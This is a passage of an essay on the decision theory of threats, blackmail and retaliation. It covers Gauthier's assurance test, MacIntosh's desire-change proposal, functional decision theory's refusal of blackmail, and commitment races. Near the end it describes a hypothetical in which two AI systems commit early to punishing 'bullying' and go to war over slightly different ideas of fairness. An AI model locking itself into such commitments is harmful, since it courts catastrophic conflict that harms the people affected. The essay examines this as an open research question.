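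MacIntosh also looked for an account of intention that might make the argument work. If intending to do something means no longer thinking about whether to do it, player 2 still has every reason to start thinking again after a grab. If it means installing something like a deadman switch in herself, which will make her retaliate whatever she then prefers, installing the switch might well be rational. But the switch works like the agent in Schelling's example who punishes on somebody else's behalf, and it gives her no reason to think the punishment itself is rational.

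### Keeping assurances and dropping failed threats

A decade later, in *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) withdrew his defence of carrying out failed threats. Player 2 formed her intention because she believed it was her best course. She learns from the grab that her belief was mistaken, however reasonable it was at the time, and if she punishes him anyway, she ignores what she has learned.

He still thought that rational agents should honour assurances, and he explained why with a story adapted from Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and her neighbour's a week later. Both do better if they harvest together. The neighbour will help first only if he expects help in return, and he is too good a judge of sincerity for her to fool him. She is about to sell the farm and retire to Florida, so her reputation doesn't matter. Once he has helped her, helping him would only make her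 worse off. If she always does what is best for her from then on, she will not help him. The neighbour foresees this, so each of them harvests alone.

Gauthier's solution uses intentional compatibility. An act is intentionally compatible with an agent's earlier actions if she could have taken them while consciously intending the act. Staying at home is compatible with having bought a plane ticket, because people can buy tickets without meaning to use them. Refusing to help the neighbour is not compatible with having sincerely assured him of help, because nobody can sincerely give that assurance while meaning to refuse.

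When an earlier commitment of this kind rules out some of her present options, the agent estimates how well her life will go if she takes the best option compatible with it, and how well it would have gone if she had never made such a commitment. If keeping the commitment is at least as good, she should take the best compatible option. Otherwise, she should ignore the commitment and take the best of all her present options.

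The table applies the test to player 2's threat and to the farmer, using payoffs from one of Gauthier's own examples.

| Situation | Keeping the commitment | Never having made one | Breaking it now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbour has helped, as the farmer hoped | 8 | 5 | 10 | She helps him |
| Player 1 has grabbed despite the threat | 0 | 3 | 3 | She accepts |

The farmer could get 10 by breaking her word, but the test does not compare 8 with 10. Gauthier needs this feature because nobody would deal with a person who could go back on any offer that turned out to be too generous. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for something worth $100 to him and then realizes that the seller would have taken $50. He still has to pay, because he is no worse off than if he had made no offer. But someone who promises to meet a friend "come what may", forgetting that she needs the time to prepare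 for a crucial interview, may break the promise, because keeping it would leave her worse off than if she had promised nothing.

Drinking the toxin also passes the test, since a million dollars and a day's illness is better than neither. Gauthier imagines that the billionaire would pay someone who had herself strapped to a couch all night with a tube in her mouth, ready to deliver the toxin in the morning. Most people would put up with that for a million dollars. Deciding to drink the toxin would get her the same money without the bad night, so he thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin." Bratman, who sees intentions as partial plans, disagrees with Gauthier about the puzzle.

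An ordinary threat can't pass this test because the speaker would rather put up with the offence than retaliate. If the threat fails, carrying it out must leave her worse off than if she had never made it, unless she misjudged the costs, and she can see this beforehand. Gauthier therefore concluded that a rational agent could not sincerely make a one-off threat, and he admitted that this was somewhat embarrassing because he had defended deterrence more than once.

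The test also blocks some useful assurances. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the farmer will get 0 instead of 8 from helping the neighbour in return. Her average is still 6.4, which beats the 5 she gets alone, so she would like to assure him of her help. But if returning his help would get her 0, the test requires her to refuse, because 0 is less than 5. The neighbour gets 10 if they help each other, 0 if he alone helps, and 9 if he harvests alone. With only an 80% chance that she will return his help, he would average 8 by helping her, so he harvests alone. An unconditional assurance would have made both of them better off on average.

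Gauthier's remedy was to apply the test to policies as well as to single commitments. Suppose player 2 faces 20 opponents who would all grab if she had no policy, which would give her 60 in total. She adopts a policy of threatening and punishing, and 12 of them share. She gets 156 from those 12 and nothing from the other eight. She gives up 3 each time she punishes, but she is still far better off than if she had never adopted the policy, so she should punish. She would be better off even if only five of the 20 shared.

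A policy can justify only limited losses. If she would lose 200 by carrying out one threat, that would wipe out all the policy's gains, and by the test she should back down. Gauthier calls a threat that would bring utter disaster on the person who made it "apocalyptic", and says that no rational agent can sincerely make one. All-out nuclear retaliation would presumably count. So the 1994 theory might support a shop's policy of prosecuting every thief at a loss, but not a one-time threat against one person with no policy behind it.

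### Changing what one wants

MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, argues that Gauthier's second theory fails even for assurances. Once the neighbour has helped, the farmer can form a new intention not to help him, and by her own preferences that is now the best intention to have. The neighbour can foresee this, so he won't help. Gauthier had replied in correspondence that an agent who gives up her commitments like this does not have the most useful way of deliberating. MacIntosh agrees, but he thinks she will keep giving them up as long as her original preferences remain.

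MacIntosh also doubts that Gauthier had good grounds for treating threats and assurances differently. An agent who refuses to make threats avoids a small risk of having to do something disastrous, but accepts an attack that she could very probably have prevented. For player 2, this means choosing a guaranteed payoff of 3 over an average of 11.7. And if it is irrational to give up 3 to punish a grab, why is it rational for the farmer to give up 2 by helping? MacIntosh grants that the cases differ, because the farmer is still better off than if she had never committed herself, and he finds the intuitions on either side hard to weigh.

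MacIntosh's main objection is that the 1994 theory implies contradictory advice. Player 2 could have somebody brainwash her into wanting revenge. Under the theory, she should do this because it would probably make player 1 share. MacIntosh argues that the theory also implies she should not, because she would end up with an intention that it forbids.

MacIntosh's own solution keeps the ordinary rule that people should do what best satisfies the desires they have when they act, but their desires have to change. If player 2 wants money, and wanting to punish grabbers would get her more of it, she should first come to want to punish them. Suppose she comes to value punishing a grabber at 5. After a grab she would rather punish than keep the 3, so she can easily form the intention to punish. She won't go back on it either, because she now judges by her new desires. In Schelling's terms, her threat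 has become a warning. Anger has a similar effect in Dufwenberg and colleagues' model, but it comes from disappointment rather than a decision.

Kavka had seen this way out and found it disturbing. His nation's leaders would have to become people who care more about retribution than about millions of innocent lives, perhaps through re-education. He called this self-corruption, and counted it as a further paradox that a good person might be morally right to attempt it. Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, describes a more basic doubt about whether a rational agent can have senseless and destructive revenge as an end. MacIntosh expects many philosophers to say that changing one's aims for this purpose is bad faith, and he answers that any theory which rules it out contradicts itself.

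Even if he is right, his proposal is about which desires player 2 should adopt before the grab. If player 1 has already grabbed and she still cares only about the money, then by his rule she should accept. Most people in her position have probably not changed their desires in advance, and someone answering an unexpected question has had no time to.

### Judging the intention and the act separately

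The usual reply to Gauthier is that an intention can be rational even though acting on it would not be. Kavka's analysis already suggests this, since he treated forming an intention and carrying it out as separate acts and thought the puzzles came from judging a single intention by both. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains*, similarly holds that it may be right to form a deterrent intention and wrong to fulfil it, though he adds that forming it can also be wrong, for instance because it is too risky. For player 2, forming the intention is worth 11.7, compared with 3 for not forming it, and acting on it is worth 0, compared with 3 for not acting on it. These are different acts with different effects, so there is no contradiction in saying that she should form the intention but not act on it.

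The same distinction weakens MacIntosh's charge of contradictory advice. A theory can recommend that player 2 arrange the brainwashing because of its effects, and still imply that the resulting intention is irrational. This is a contradiction only if an intention's irrationality rules out every step that might produce it, and a defender of the usual reply has no reason to accept that.

Gauthier discusses this reply, in which an objector, possibly Derek Parfit, says that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. Gauthier objects that rational people would then have to outwit their own rationality to get what they want, and he thinks we should prefer an account that avoids this if there is one. His objection has some force in the farmer's case but much less for a failed threat, because his own 1994 account also leaves an agent unable to make some threats that would benefit her. He conceded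 that no account of reasons could make a person's life go best as judged from every point in it. Once player 1 has grabbed, it is hard to see what player 2 would achieve by punishing him, except consistency with a plan that has already failed.

The usual reply does have a drawback, since player 2 may be unable to form the useful intention just by deciding to. She may need a contract, a hired agent or a quicker temper. Kavka notes that a vengeful person could form it easily, since she would want to punish the offender however much it harmed others.

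### Having the intention and saying so

Everyone in this debate discusses an agent who sincerely forms the intention to retaliate, or tries to, because of its effect on somebody else. They set up their examples so that only a sincere intention will work. In MacIntosh's version, the enemy can see the agent's character, so she cannot bluff. Gauthier considers only cases where sincerity serves the agent better than deception. Kavka builds the same restriction into his definition, and remarks that real cases are rare because bluffing is generally a promising alternative.

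A person who has only said "I would retaliate" may not intend to. If she was bluffing, the 1984 argument does not apply to her, because it derives a rational act from a rational intention and she had no intention to retaliate. The 1994 test does not restrict her either, because accepting a grab is intentionally compatible with having bluffed about it. Both points also hold if she was predicting her own behaviour or had not yet made up her mind.

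Sincerely intending to retaliate is not enough to make retaliation rational. Someone asked what she would do may answer out of anger or habit, without considering whether the intention will deter anyone. Even Gauthier's 1984 argument would apply to her only if she had actually decided to retaliate and if, given what she knew at the time, that decision offered the best expected outcome.

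## Why timeless decision theory and its successors refuse to give in to threats

In the share-or-grab game, player 1 receives the threat and must decide how to respond. So far he has shared whenever he thought punishment likely enough, but timeless decision theory and its successors often recommend ignoring the threat. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue for this in *Functional Decision Theory* with a case of blackmail. Under functional decision theory (FDT), their successor to timeless decision theory, an agent asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, and the outcome includes whatever other people do because they predicted that output.

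### The mechanical blackmail

A blackmailer has information that incriminates herself and her target. She has written a program that sends the target a blackmail letter and then publishes the information online, which would cost each of them $1,000,000, unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she cannot stop it. She can predict perfectly how the target would respond to the letter, and she runs the program only if she predicts payment. The target has received the letter and must decide whether to pay.

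Carl, who follows causal decision theory, pays. The program is already running, so he can lose either $1,000 or $1,000,000. The blackmailer can follow this reasoning too, so she knows that it is safe to start. Beforehand, Carl would have paid up to $1,000 for a device that was sure to make him refuse. The book review *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"* quotes Schelling's remark that a severe and certain enough penalty for paying blackmail can protect the potential victim. Here, a law that fined Carl more than $999,000 for paying would make him refuse.

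Fiona, who follows FDT, doesn't need the device or the law to refuse. If her decision procedure responds to such a letter by paying, the blackmailer will predict this and run the program, and Fiona will lose $1,000. If it responds by refusing, the blackmailer will predict that and not run the program, because she would lose $1,000,000 herself by running it against someone who refuses. Fiona then loses nothing, so she refuses.

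With a perfect predictor, a letter could never reach anyone who would refuse it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also consider a blackmailer who has a 0.09% chance of wrongly predicting that the target will pay. Refusing now costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000, or $900 on average, while paying costs $1,000. Fiona still refuses, even when she is holding a letter that reached her by mistake. At an error rate of 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average and she would pay. (The paper prints this second rate as 0.011%, which looks like a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110.)

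### What the argument needs

Refusing makes sense for Fiona only if three things are true of the blackmailer:

1. She predicts the target's response well.
2. She acts on her prediction, and does not threaten people she expects to refuse.
3. She would not have done the harm anyway for some other reason.

How well she must predict depends on how large the harm is compared with the demand. Suppose she is equally accurate about people who would pay and people who would refuse, and call her accuracy *a*. Those who would pay lose the demand whenever she is right about them, and those who would refuse suffer the harm whenever she is wrong. Refusing is better on average if

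(1 − *a*) × harm < *a* × demand.

| Demand | Harm | Refusing is better if her accuracy is above |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $9,000 | 90% |
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | about 99.9% |
| $1 | $1,000,000 | about 99.9999% |

In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, taking only the opaque box gives the better average at any accuracy above 50.05%. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *quantum suicide decision theory and the multiverse* points out this difference and adds that people may meet a predictor who is 55% or 90% accurate, but never a perfect one. Against a 90% accurate blackmailer, Fiona should refuse only if the harm is less than nine times the demand.

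Suppose the blackmailer could predict Fiona perfectly but doesn't, and instead runs the program against everyone on a list. Fiona's response then no longer affects whether the program runs. She loses $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses, so she pays, just as Carl does. She should also pay if she can't tell which kind of blackmailer she is dealing with and thinks that more than 1 in 1,000 blackmailers write to everyone, because a policy of refusing would then cost her more than $1,000 on average.

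The blackmailer might also bear a grudge, sending letters only to people who will pay but publishing everyone else's secrets without writing to them first. Refusing would then spare Fiona the letter but not the publication, so again she pays. She is in effect buying her way out of a harm that was coming anyway. Similarly, FDT does not imply that borrowers should stop paying their mortgages. A bank repossesses houses to get its money back, and it would do so even if it expected nobody to pay in response to a warning.

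Yudkowsky and Soares describe another letter. Whether it arrives depends on how the target would respond, but the harm does not. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and writes to her only if exactly one of these is true: the house has no termites and she will respond by paying $1,000, or it has termites and she will not pay. Once she has the letter, paying would show that the house has no termites, but it would not affect whether the house has them, so Carl and Fiona both refuse to pay.

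### After the letter has arrived

Fiona refuses because people who refuse rarely get blackmail letters, but that advantage seems to be gone if she already has one. Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, makes this objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." In his example, the target can escape ruin by paying $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and the target is certain never to face a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay.

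The $1 demand makes the objection vivid, but it also makes FDT less likely to recommend refusing. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, Fiona refuses only if the blackmailer's accuracy is above about 99.9999%. Still, the objection applies equally to the $1,000 demand with a 0.09% error rate, where Yudkowsky and Soares want her to refuse.

One reply, from the LessWrong discussion, is that someone who foresaw the blackmail would want to commit herself to refusing before any letter arrived. As in the toxin puzzle, she cannot get the benefit of committing while planning to change her mind later, because a good predictor would see that she would pay and would send her the letter. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it is rational to behave predictably as though one had. This is close to Gauthier's 1984 argument about retaliation and faces the same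 difficulty once the letter has arrived.

Suppose 10,000 people would all pay and another 10,000 would all refuse. If everyone who would pay gets a letter, the first group loses $10 million in total. At the 0.09% error rate, about nine people in the second group get letters by mistake, and they lose $9 million in total. The people who refuse do better as a group, but each of those nine could have saved $999,000 by paying. Schwarz says that whether FDT agents do better depends on how success is measured, and here it depends on whether one counts everybody or only the people who got letters. Everyone has a good reason to want to be someone who refuses. It is less clear that any of the nine has a reason to refuse, since she has already been blackmailed despite the lower chance of it.

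Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises, and *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the debate as having reached an impasse. But people can have reasons to refuse blackmail without accepting FDT. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion points out that paying once shows the blackmailer that the victim will pay, so she can demand more later. Carl would refuse the first demand if he expected meeting the later ones to be worse for him than publication. Schwarz adds that a causal decision theorist with enough pride might prefer exposing the blackmailer to paying her, even if it ruined him. If she knew that, she would leave him alone. Like MacIntosh's remedy, this relies on a change of desires, but in the person receiving the threat.

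### Telling a threat from an offer or a natural hazard

FDT applies the same rule to threats as to any other decision. An agent only needs to know what depends on its decision procedure, including whether the harm would have come if it were going to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares say they have no general method for working out these dependencies from observation, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. For now, people who discuss these theories use rougher tests to separate threats from offers, warnings and natural hazards.

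One test compares the hearer's position with a baseline, usually what would have happened if the speaker had never approached her. The blackmail letter leaves Fiona worse off than the baseline whatever she does, while an offer to sell her a bicycle doesn't, because she can ignore it. The other test depends on the speaker's motive, much like Schelling's distinction between warnings and threats. Suppose a company tells a supplier it will stop buying unless the price falls by 5%. This is a useful warning if the company has found a cheaper supplier, but a threat if switching would hurt the company and it is only hoping for a discount.

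The motive test and the baseline test can disagree. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects. If he rejects, neither gets anything. Suppose the second player announces that he will reject any offer below $5. Rejecting $4 would cost him $4, and he would do it only to get a better offer, so the motive test classes his announcement as a threat. The baseline test does not if the baseline is what the proposer would get without a deal, which is nothing. The announcement does count as a threat if the baseline is a game in which the second player accepts any offer, because it then leaves the proposer worse off.

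The same problem arises with player 2's threat to punish a grab. She would punish only to influence player 1, so it counts as a threat by the motive test. By the baseline test, the answer depends on whether he was entitled to grab. If sharing is the baseline, the grab is the harm and she is protecting herself against it. A player 1 who ignored everything he classed as a threat would have a strong incentive to think he was entitled to grab.

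Natural hazards raise a further problem, which discussions of these theories illustrate with a stone that has "Threat" written on it. The stone stands for a player with known payoffs who does the same thing however the other player would respond. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A stone never swerves, and it apparently doesn't act on any prediction about Fiona, so by the earlier reasoning she should get out of its way. But if she always does, anyone who wants something from her has a reason to become like a stone, as a company can by sending an employee who has no authority to negotiate. One proposal is therefore that she should respond to a stone exactly as she would to any other threatener with the same payoffs.

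Taken literally, the proposal sounds absurd, since any sensible driver swerves to avoid a boulder rolling down a hill. Its defenders reply that Fiona should swerve if the boulder fell naturally, because refusing to swerve would not prevent landslides. If somebody rolled it at her because drivers tend to swerve, refusing to swerve removes the reason for rolling it.

This answer depends on the driver being able to tell natural boulders from those people roll at her. Suppose she loses 1 unit of utility by swerving and 100 by crashing, and that a policy of never swerving would stop people from rolling boulders at her. If she can't tell which boulders are natural, never swerving is better than always swerving only if fewer than 1 in 100 of the boulders she would meet if she always swerved are natural. People who make threats also have a reason to make their boulders look natural. If both sides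 try to become the one that doesn't respond to the other, the literature calls this a commitment race.

### Giving in some of the time

An agent who always refuses loses a lot when the threatener has already committed himself. Some followers of these theories suggest giving in with a probability just low enough that the threatener would have done better by not making the threat. In the ultimatum game, suppose the responder considers $5 fair but is offered $4, which leaves $6 for the proposer. The responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then averages slightly less than the $5 he would have got by making a fair offer. The responder averages about $3.33, whereas he would get nothing by always rejecting the low offer.

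In one version of chicken, a driver who goes straight gets 5 if the other swerves, the one who swerves loses 1, and both lose 100 in a crash. They could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each of them 2 on average. Take that as the fair payoff. Now one driver commits himself to going straight. If the other gives in with probability *p*, the threat is not worth making as long as

5*p* − 100(1 − *p*) < 2, which means *p* < 102/105, or about 97.1%.

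| Response to the threat | Threatener's average | Threatened driver's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always give in | 5 | −1 |
| Give in 97% of the time | 1.85 | −3.97 |
| Never give in | −100 | −100 |

Giving in 97% of the time leaves the threatened driver slightly worse off than always giving in, but the threatener then gets less than the payoff of 2 he could have had by agreeing to the coin toss.

The LessWrong discussion mentions a similar strategy for the mechanical blackmail, in which the victim refuses just often enough that the blackmailer makes no money on average. The blackmailer gains $1,000 when she pays and loses $1,000,000 when she refuses, so a refusal rate just above 1 in 1,001 is enough. With this policy, she loses about $2,000 per letter on average, counting both the payments and the rare disaster, compared with $1,000,000 per letter if she always refuses.

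This works only because a refusal hurts the blackmailer so badly. If publication did her no harm, any chance of payment would make the letter worth sending, and the victim would have to refuse every time. The threatener also has to know, or predict, that the victim will sometimes refuse. A driver who expects Fiona to always swerve will threaten her anyway, and 3% of those threats will end in a crash.

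Fiona also needs to know what the threatener could gain or lose. Suppose she thinks he could gain as much as 20, instead of 5, if she swerves. To be sure that he doesn't benefit from making the threat, she must give in less than 85% of the time, and her average falls to about −16. If he might also lose only 10 in a crash, she must give in less than 40% of the time, and her average falls to about −60. A threatener who posed as a madman, as Nixon did, would therefore get his way less often against someone following this rule.

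Under the proposal, Fiona should not give in at all if she knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs. This is hard to accept as general advice, because someone who knows nothing about a threatener's payoffs often has little reason to think he predicted her response. A mugger who has never seen Fiona probably did not choose her by predicting whether she would hand over her wallet. Unless enough people reason as she does for muggers to notice, refusing will not make her less likely to be robbed, so by FDT's own reasoning she should hand over the wallet.

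## When an agent following these theories would retaliate

An agent who follows FDT can also be the one making the threat. Suppose Fiona is player 2 in the share-or-grab game, and player 1 predicts perfectly how she would respond to a grab. She gets 13 if she would punish him and 3 if she would accept, so she is better off as someone who would punish, and she never has to carry out the punishment.

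If player 1 grabs anyway, punishing him lowers player 2's payoff by 3 and gains her nothing. Under Gauthier's 1994 test, she would accept the grab. She would punish it under FDT if a policy of punishing grabs gives her a higher average payoff, counting all the occasions when player 1 shares because of that policy. Whether she should retaliate at a loss under FDT therefore depends on how common those occasions are.

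### When player 1 is a poor judge of people

Let *r* be the probability that player 1 correctly foresees how player 2 would respond, and suppose he grabs only when he foresees acceptance. If she would punish, he shares with probability *r* and she gets 13. Otherwise he grabs, she punishes him and she gets nothing, so her average is 13*r*. If she would accept, he grabs with probability *r* and she gets 3, but when he misreads her he shares and she gets 13. Her average is then 3*r* + 13(1 − *r*), or 13 − 10*r*. Punishing is the better policy if

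13*r* > 13 − 10*r*, which means *r* > 13/23, or about 57%.

| Player 1's accuracy | Average if she would punish | Average if she would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.5 | 8 |
| 60% | 7.8 | 7 |
| 75% | 9.75 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 11.7 | 4 |
| 100% | 13 | 3 |

If his prediction is only 50% accurate, he shares half the time whether or not she is a punisher. Being a punisher then only makes her lose 3 when he doesn't share.

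The 57% threshold assumes that player 1 acts on his forecast, which he should do only if the forecast is accurate enough. If half the people in player 2's position would punish, a forecast of punishment is right with probability *r*, and player 1 does better to share only if *r* is above 10/17, or 59%. If only three in ten would punish, which is roughly the rate in Dufwenberg and colleagues' experiment, most people are safe to grab from, and *r* must be above 77% before a forecast of punishment should stop him. Below that, he does better to grab even from people he expects to punish, so a disposition to punish gains player 2 nothing.

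Strangers probably fall short of 77%. Dufwenberg and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73 between player 2's stated plan in the experiment and what she then did, so even her own plan was an imperfect guide to her behaviour.

Strangers can hear a threat, however, and after one, player 1 shared 66% of the time. Suppose that figure holds for these payoffs whether or not the threat is sincere. Someone who makes the threat and punishes player 1 for grabbing averages 0.66 × 13, or about 8.6. Someone who makes the threat but accepts the grab averages about 9.6, because she also gets 3 whenever the threat fails. Bluffing therefore earns more among people who can't tell a bluff from a sincere threat, at least until enough people bluff that threats stop working.

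### Opponents who grab regardless

Some opponents don't try to foresee anything. They may be desperate, or it may never have occurred to them that player 2 could respond. Let a share *s* of opponents grab regardless, and let the rest predict her perfectly. If she would punish, she gets 13 from the predictors and nothing from the others. If she would accept, everybody grabs and she gets 3 each time. Punishing is better if

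13(1 − *s*) > 3, which means *s* < 10/13, or about 77%.

Three opponents out of four could grab from her, and leave her with nothing, and the policy would still pay.

Fiona can safely make an exception only for people she can identify by something other than the grab, such as a man who is plainly too drunk to think ahead. FDT tells her to accept his grab, just as it tells her to pay a blackmailer who writes to everyone, because her response had no influence on what he did. The grab alone is not a safe reason to accept. Predictors never grab from a punisher, so anyone who does grab from Fiona can't be a predictor, and punishing him looks pointless. But if she accepted grabs for that reason, the predictors would foresee it and grab too.

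The 77% figure also assumes that the other opponents predict perfectly. If their accuracy is *r*, punishing is better when (1 − *s*)(23*r* − 13) > 3*s*.

| Accuracy of those who try to predict her | Punishing is better if the share who grab regardless is below |
|---|---|
| 100% | 77% |
| 90% | 72% |
| 70% | 51% |
| 60% | 21% |

So when people predict one another poorly, a small share of reckless opponents is enough to make retaliation a losing policy. At 60% accuracy, that share is slightly more than one in five.

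Fiona can lose less by punishing only 60% of grabs, which is just enough to deter a perfect predictor. She then averages 1.20 instead of 0 against an opponent who grabs regardless, and the policy leaves her better off as long as *s* is below about 85%. But the predictor must be very precise, because he would still grab if he estimated the chance of punishment at 55%.

### The baron and the countess

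These calculations treat *s* as a fact about the population, but an opponent who reasons as Fiona does could choose to become someone who grabs regardless, hoping that she foresees this and accepts. *The Blackmail Equation*, a LessWrong post that describes a model by Yudkowsky, shows what one side needs to win such a contest.

A baron and a countess have had an affair, and each would lose 100 if it were exposed. The baron considers demanding 10 from the countess for his silence. Like player 2, he would lose by carrying out his threat. He has four possible tactics, and the countess treats whichever one he adopts as fixed and makes her best reply to it.

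| The baron's tactic | The countess's best reply | Baron gets | Countess gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the affair unless she pays | Pay | 10 | −10 |
| Reveal it whatever she does | Refuse | −100 | −100 |
| Keep quiet whatever she does | Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal it only if she pays | Refuse | 0 | 0 |

He does best by blackmailing her, and she pays. Since he never has to carry out the threat, it doesn't matter how much doing so would hurt him, even if he also promised to burn down his own palace.

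All of this follows from assuming that the baron chooses a tactic by asking how the countess would reply, while she treats his tactic as something she cannot influence. The post calls his position a "superior epistemic vantage" and notes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem has it too. Two people cannot both have it over each other, because each would have to be right that the other treats his or her choice as fixed. The countess's brother, an archduke, might have it over the baron and could then stop the blackmail by threatening to shoot him. The model doesn't determine who gets this position.

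If the countess would refuse whatever the baron did, a baron who could foresee this would not blackmail her. A baron who could not foresee it gains 10 from each victim who pays and loses 100 from each who refuses, so blackmail loses him money if more than 1 in 11 refuse. Player 2 can profit from her threat even if it fails much more often, because she gains 10 when it works and loses only 3 when it fails.

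In the comments on the post, one reader asks why the countess should not have committed beforehand to ignoring blackmail. Another answers that whoever commits first wins, provided the other side finds out. A third thinks "first" means nothing here, since each person's decision algorithm already fixes what they will do. The first reader also suggests that the countess should make an exception and pay blackmailers who would have blackmailed her even if she were certain to refuse, unless somebody deliberately made them that way.

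For Fiona, the equivalent rule is to accept grabs from people who are naturally reckless and punish those who became reckless to gain an advantage. This seems right by FDT's own reasoning, but the rule is very hard to apply because anyone who chose to become reckless will want to seem naturally so.

### The race to commit

When player 1 can also choose a policy, the outcome of the share-or-grab game depends on both players' policies. The table shows the payoffs if player 1 predicts perfectly, with his payoff listed first.

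| | She punishes grabs | She accepts grabs |
|---|---|---|
| He shares if he foresees punishment | 7, 13 | 17, 3 |
| He grabs regardless | 0, 0 | 17, 3 |

If he learns her policy before settling his own, she can make him share by being a punisher. If she learns his policy before settling hers, he can make her accept by being stubborn. If her policy is fixed, being stubborn never earns him more than being flexible, so it helps him only if it changes what she does. If she is certain to punish unless he is stubborn, being stubborn is worth trying when the chance that she backs down is above 7 in 17, about 41%. If she commits to punishing and he commits to being stubborn, each without regard to the other, neither gets anything.

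Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes this contest in general terms. He considers agents who look only at the expected consequences of their options and don't care how those options came about. Such agents are bullies, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to anyone who has already committed. Each therefore wants to commit before learning what the other has committed to. The order depends on what each agent has learned, and clock time matters only indirectly. If player 1 decides to grab without considering how player 2 would respond, he has moved first in this sense, even if player 2 made up her mind years earlier.

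The danger is that both sides commit early, while they still know very little. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying severely. They use slightly different formulas for a fair bargain, so when they meet many years later, each sees the other's demand as bullying and they end up at war. He says he is not certain that this is a big problem.

Yudkowsky thinks capable agents don't need to race to commit first, because committing early gains nothing against an agent who won't give in to commitments. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes his argument about a version with a third option, Nuke, which makes both players lose 100. A player could threaten to press Nuke unless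 the other cooperates, while planning to defect himself. But he would have no reason to threaten a rock, since a rock cannot give in. Yudkowsky concludes that a rational agent should be able to respond to offers that benefit both sides, but should respond to threats exactly as a rock would.

The post replies that a threatener might nuke the occasional rock to convince his other victims that surrender is their best option. Suppose he gains 5 from each victim who surrenders and loses 100 on each rock. His policy is then worthwhile only if almost everyone surrenders, with rocks making up fewer than 1 in 21 of the people he threatens. Yudkowsky's advice makes sense where threateners can see that enough people will refuse to surrender.

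*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) raises a more general objection. An agent that commits to a fair demand and gives in to unfair ones only some of the time avoids conflict if the other side adopts the same policy or chooses its policy as a best response. But such an agent deliberately doesn't respond to the other side's policy, for fear of being exploited, and the other side may have the same fear. Suppose both are updateless, meaning that they follow the policy that looked best before they learned anything about each other's demands. Then they are like drivers in a game of chicken who choose at the same moment. Each goes straight if he thinks the other is likely enough to swerve, so they can crash if both think this.

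Yudkowsky has also suggested a way to limit the damage when two sides disagree about what is fair. Each side lists the deals it would accept, starting with the one it considers fair. If that deal gives both sides 100, the next might give the side making the list 98 and the other side 99, and the one after that 96 and 98. Deals further down the list are worse for both, so neither side gains by exaggerating its idea of fairness, and the two lists should share a deal that avoids open conflict. DiGiovanni grants that this works if both sides take part. However, someone confident that his opponent will back down may refuse, because having fallback deals would encourage the opponent to demand more. DiGiovanni expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict on the whole, but not because their decision theory guarantees it.

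The dispute is still open. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, proposed that each side avoid simulating the other until it has made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author now claims only that the method might keep a small overlap between two commitments from becoming a disaster. In 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between powerful AI systems, still warned that the ability to make credible commitments could lock several parties into incompatible demands.

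DiGiovanni's objection seems sound. Under FDT, Fiona should choose the policy that does best given how other people's choices depend on hers. If a stubborn opponent has made sure that his choice doesn't depend on hers, she can't use FDT to conclude that it does.

### Mistakes, reprisals and first strikes

In the share-or-grab game, player 2 always knows whether player 1 grabbed. Suppose she has to judge from poor evidence, and that punishing him leaves both with nothing whether or not he grabbed. She wrongly punishes a sharer with probability *e* and fails to notice a grab with probability *m*. Sharing is better for him only if 7(1 − *e*) > 17*m*. If she misses three grabs in ten, he has a reason to grab once she wrongly punishes more than about 27% of sharers. Wrongful punishment weakens the deterrent because it makes sharing less rewarding. She also loses 13 each time she punishes a sharer,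 more than four times what she loses by punishing a real grab.

*Revenge, even though it is not your fault* (Yu, 2012) reports that people seek revenge even for unintentional harms. This is a related mistake. Punishing an accident may teach others to be careful, but it cannot work as a deterrent against choosing to cause harm, because nobody made that choice. The person punished may also see the punishment as an unprovoked attack and hit back.

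If player 1 responds to punishment by doing player 2 a further harm of *c*, a policy of punishing is worthwhile for player 2 only if the share of opponents who grab regardless is below 10/(13 + *c*). This assumes that the rest still predict her perfectly. Raising *c* from 0 to 7 lowers the limit from 77% to 50%.

Economists study reprisals with public goods games. Players choose how much to pay into a fund that benefits the whole group, and can then pay to punish one another. *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games* (Kamei and Tabero, 2025) found that punishment had only limited benefits when its targets could strike back, whether individuals or teams made the decisions.

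The prospect of reprisals can also restrain people. *The Paradoxes of Revenge in Conflicts* (2008) models two factions that both want revenge and finds that the conflict need not escalate, because each faction expects retaliation and so has a reason to fight less hard today. But *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior* reports that, despite much research, it is unclear whether aggressive displays deter aggression.

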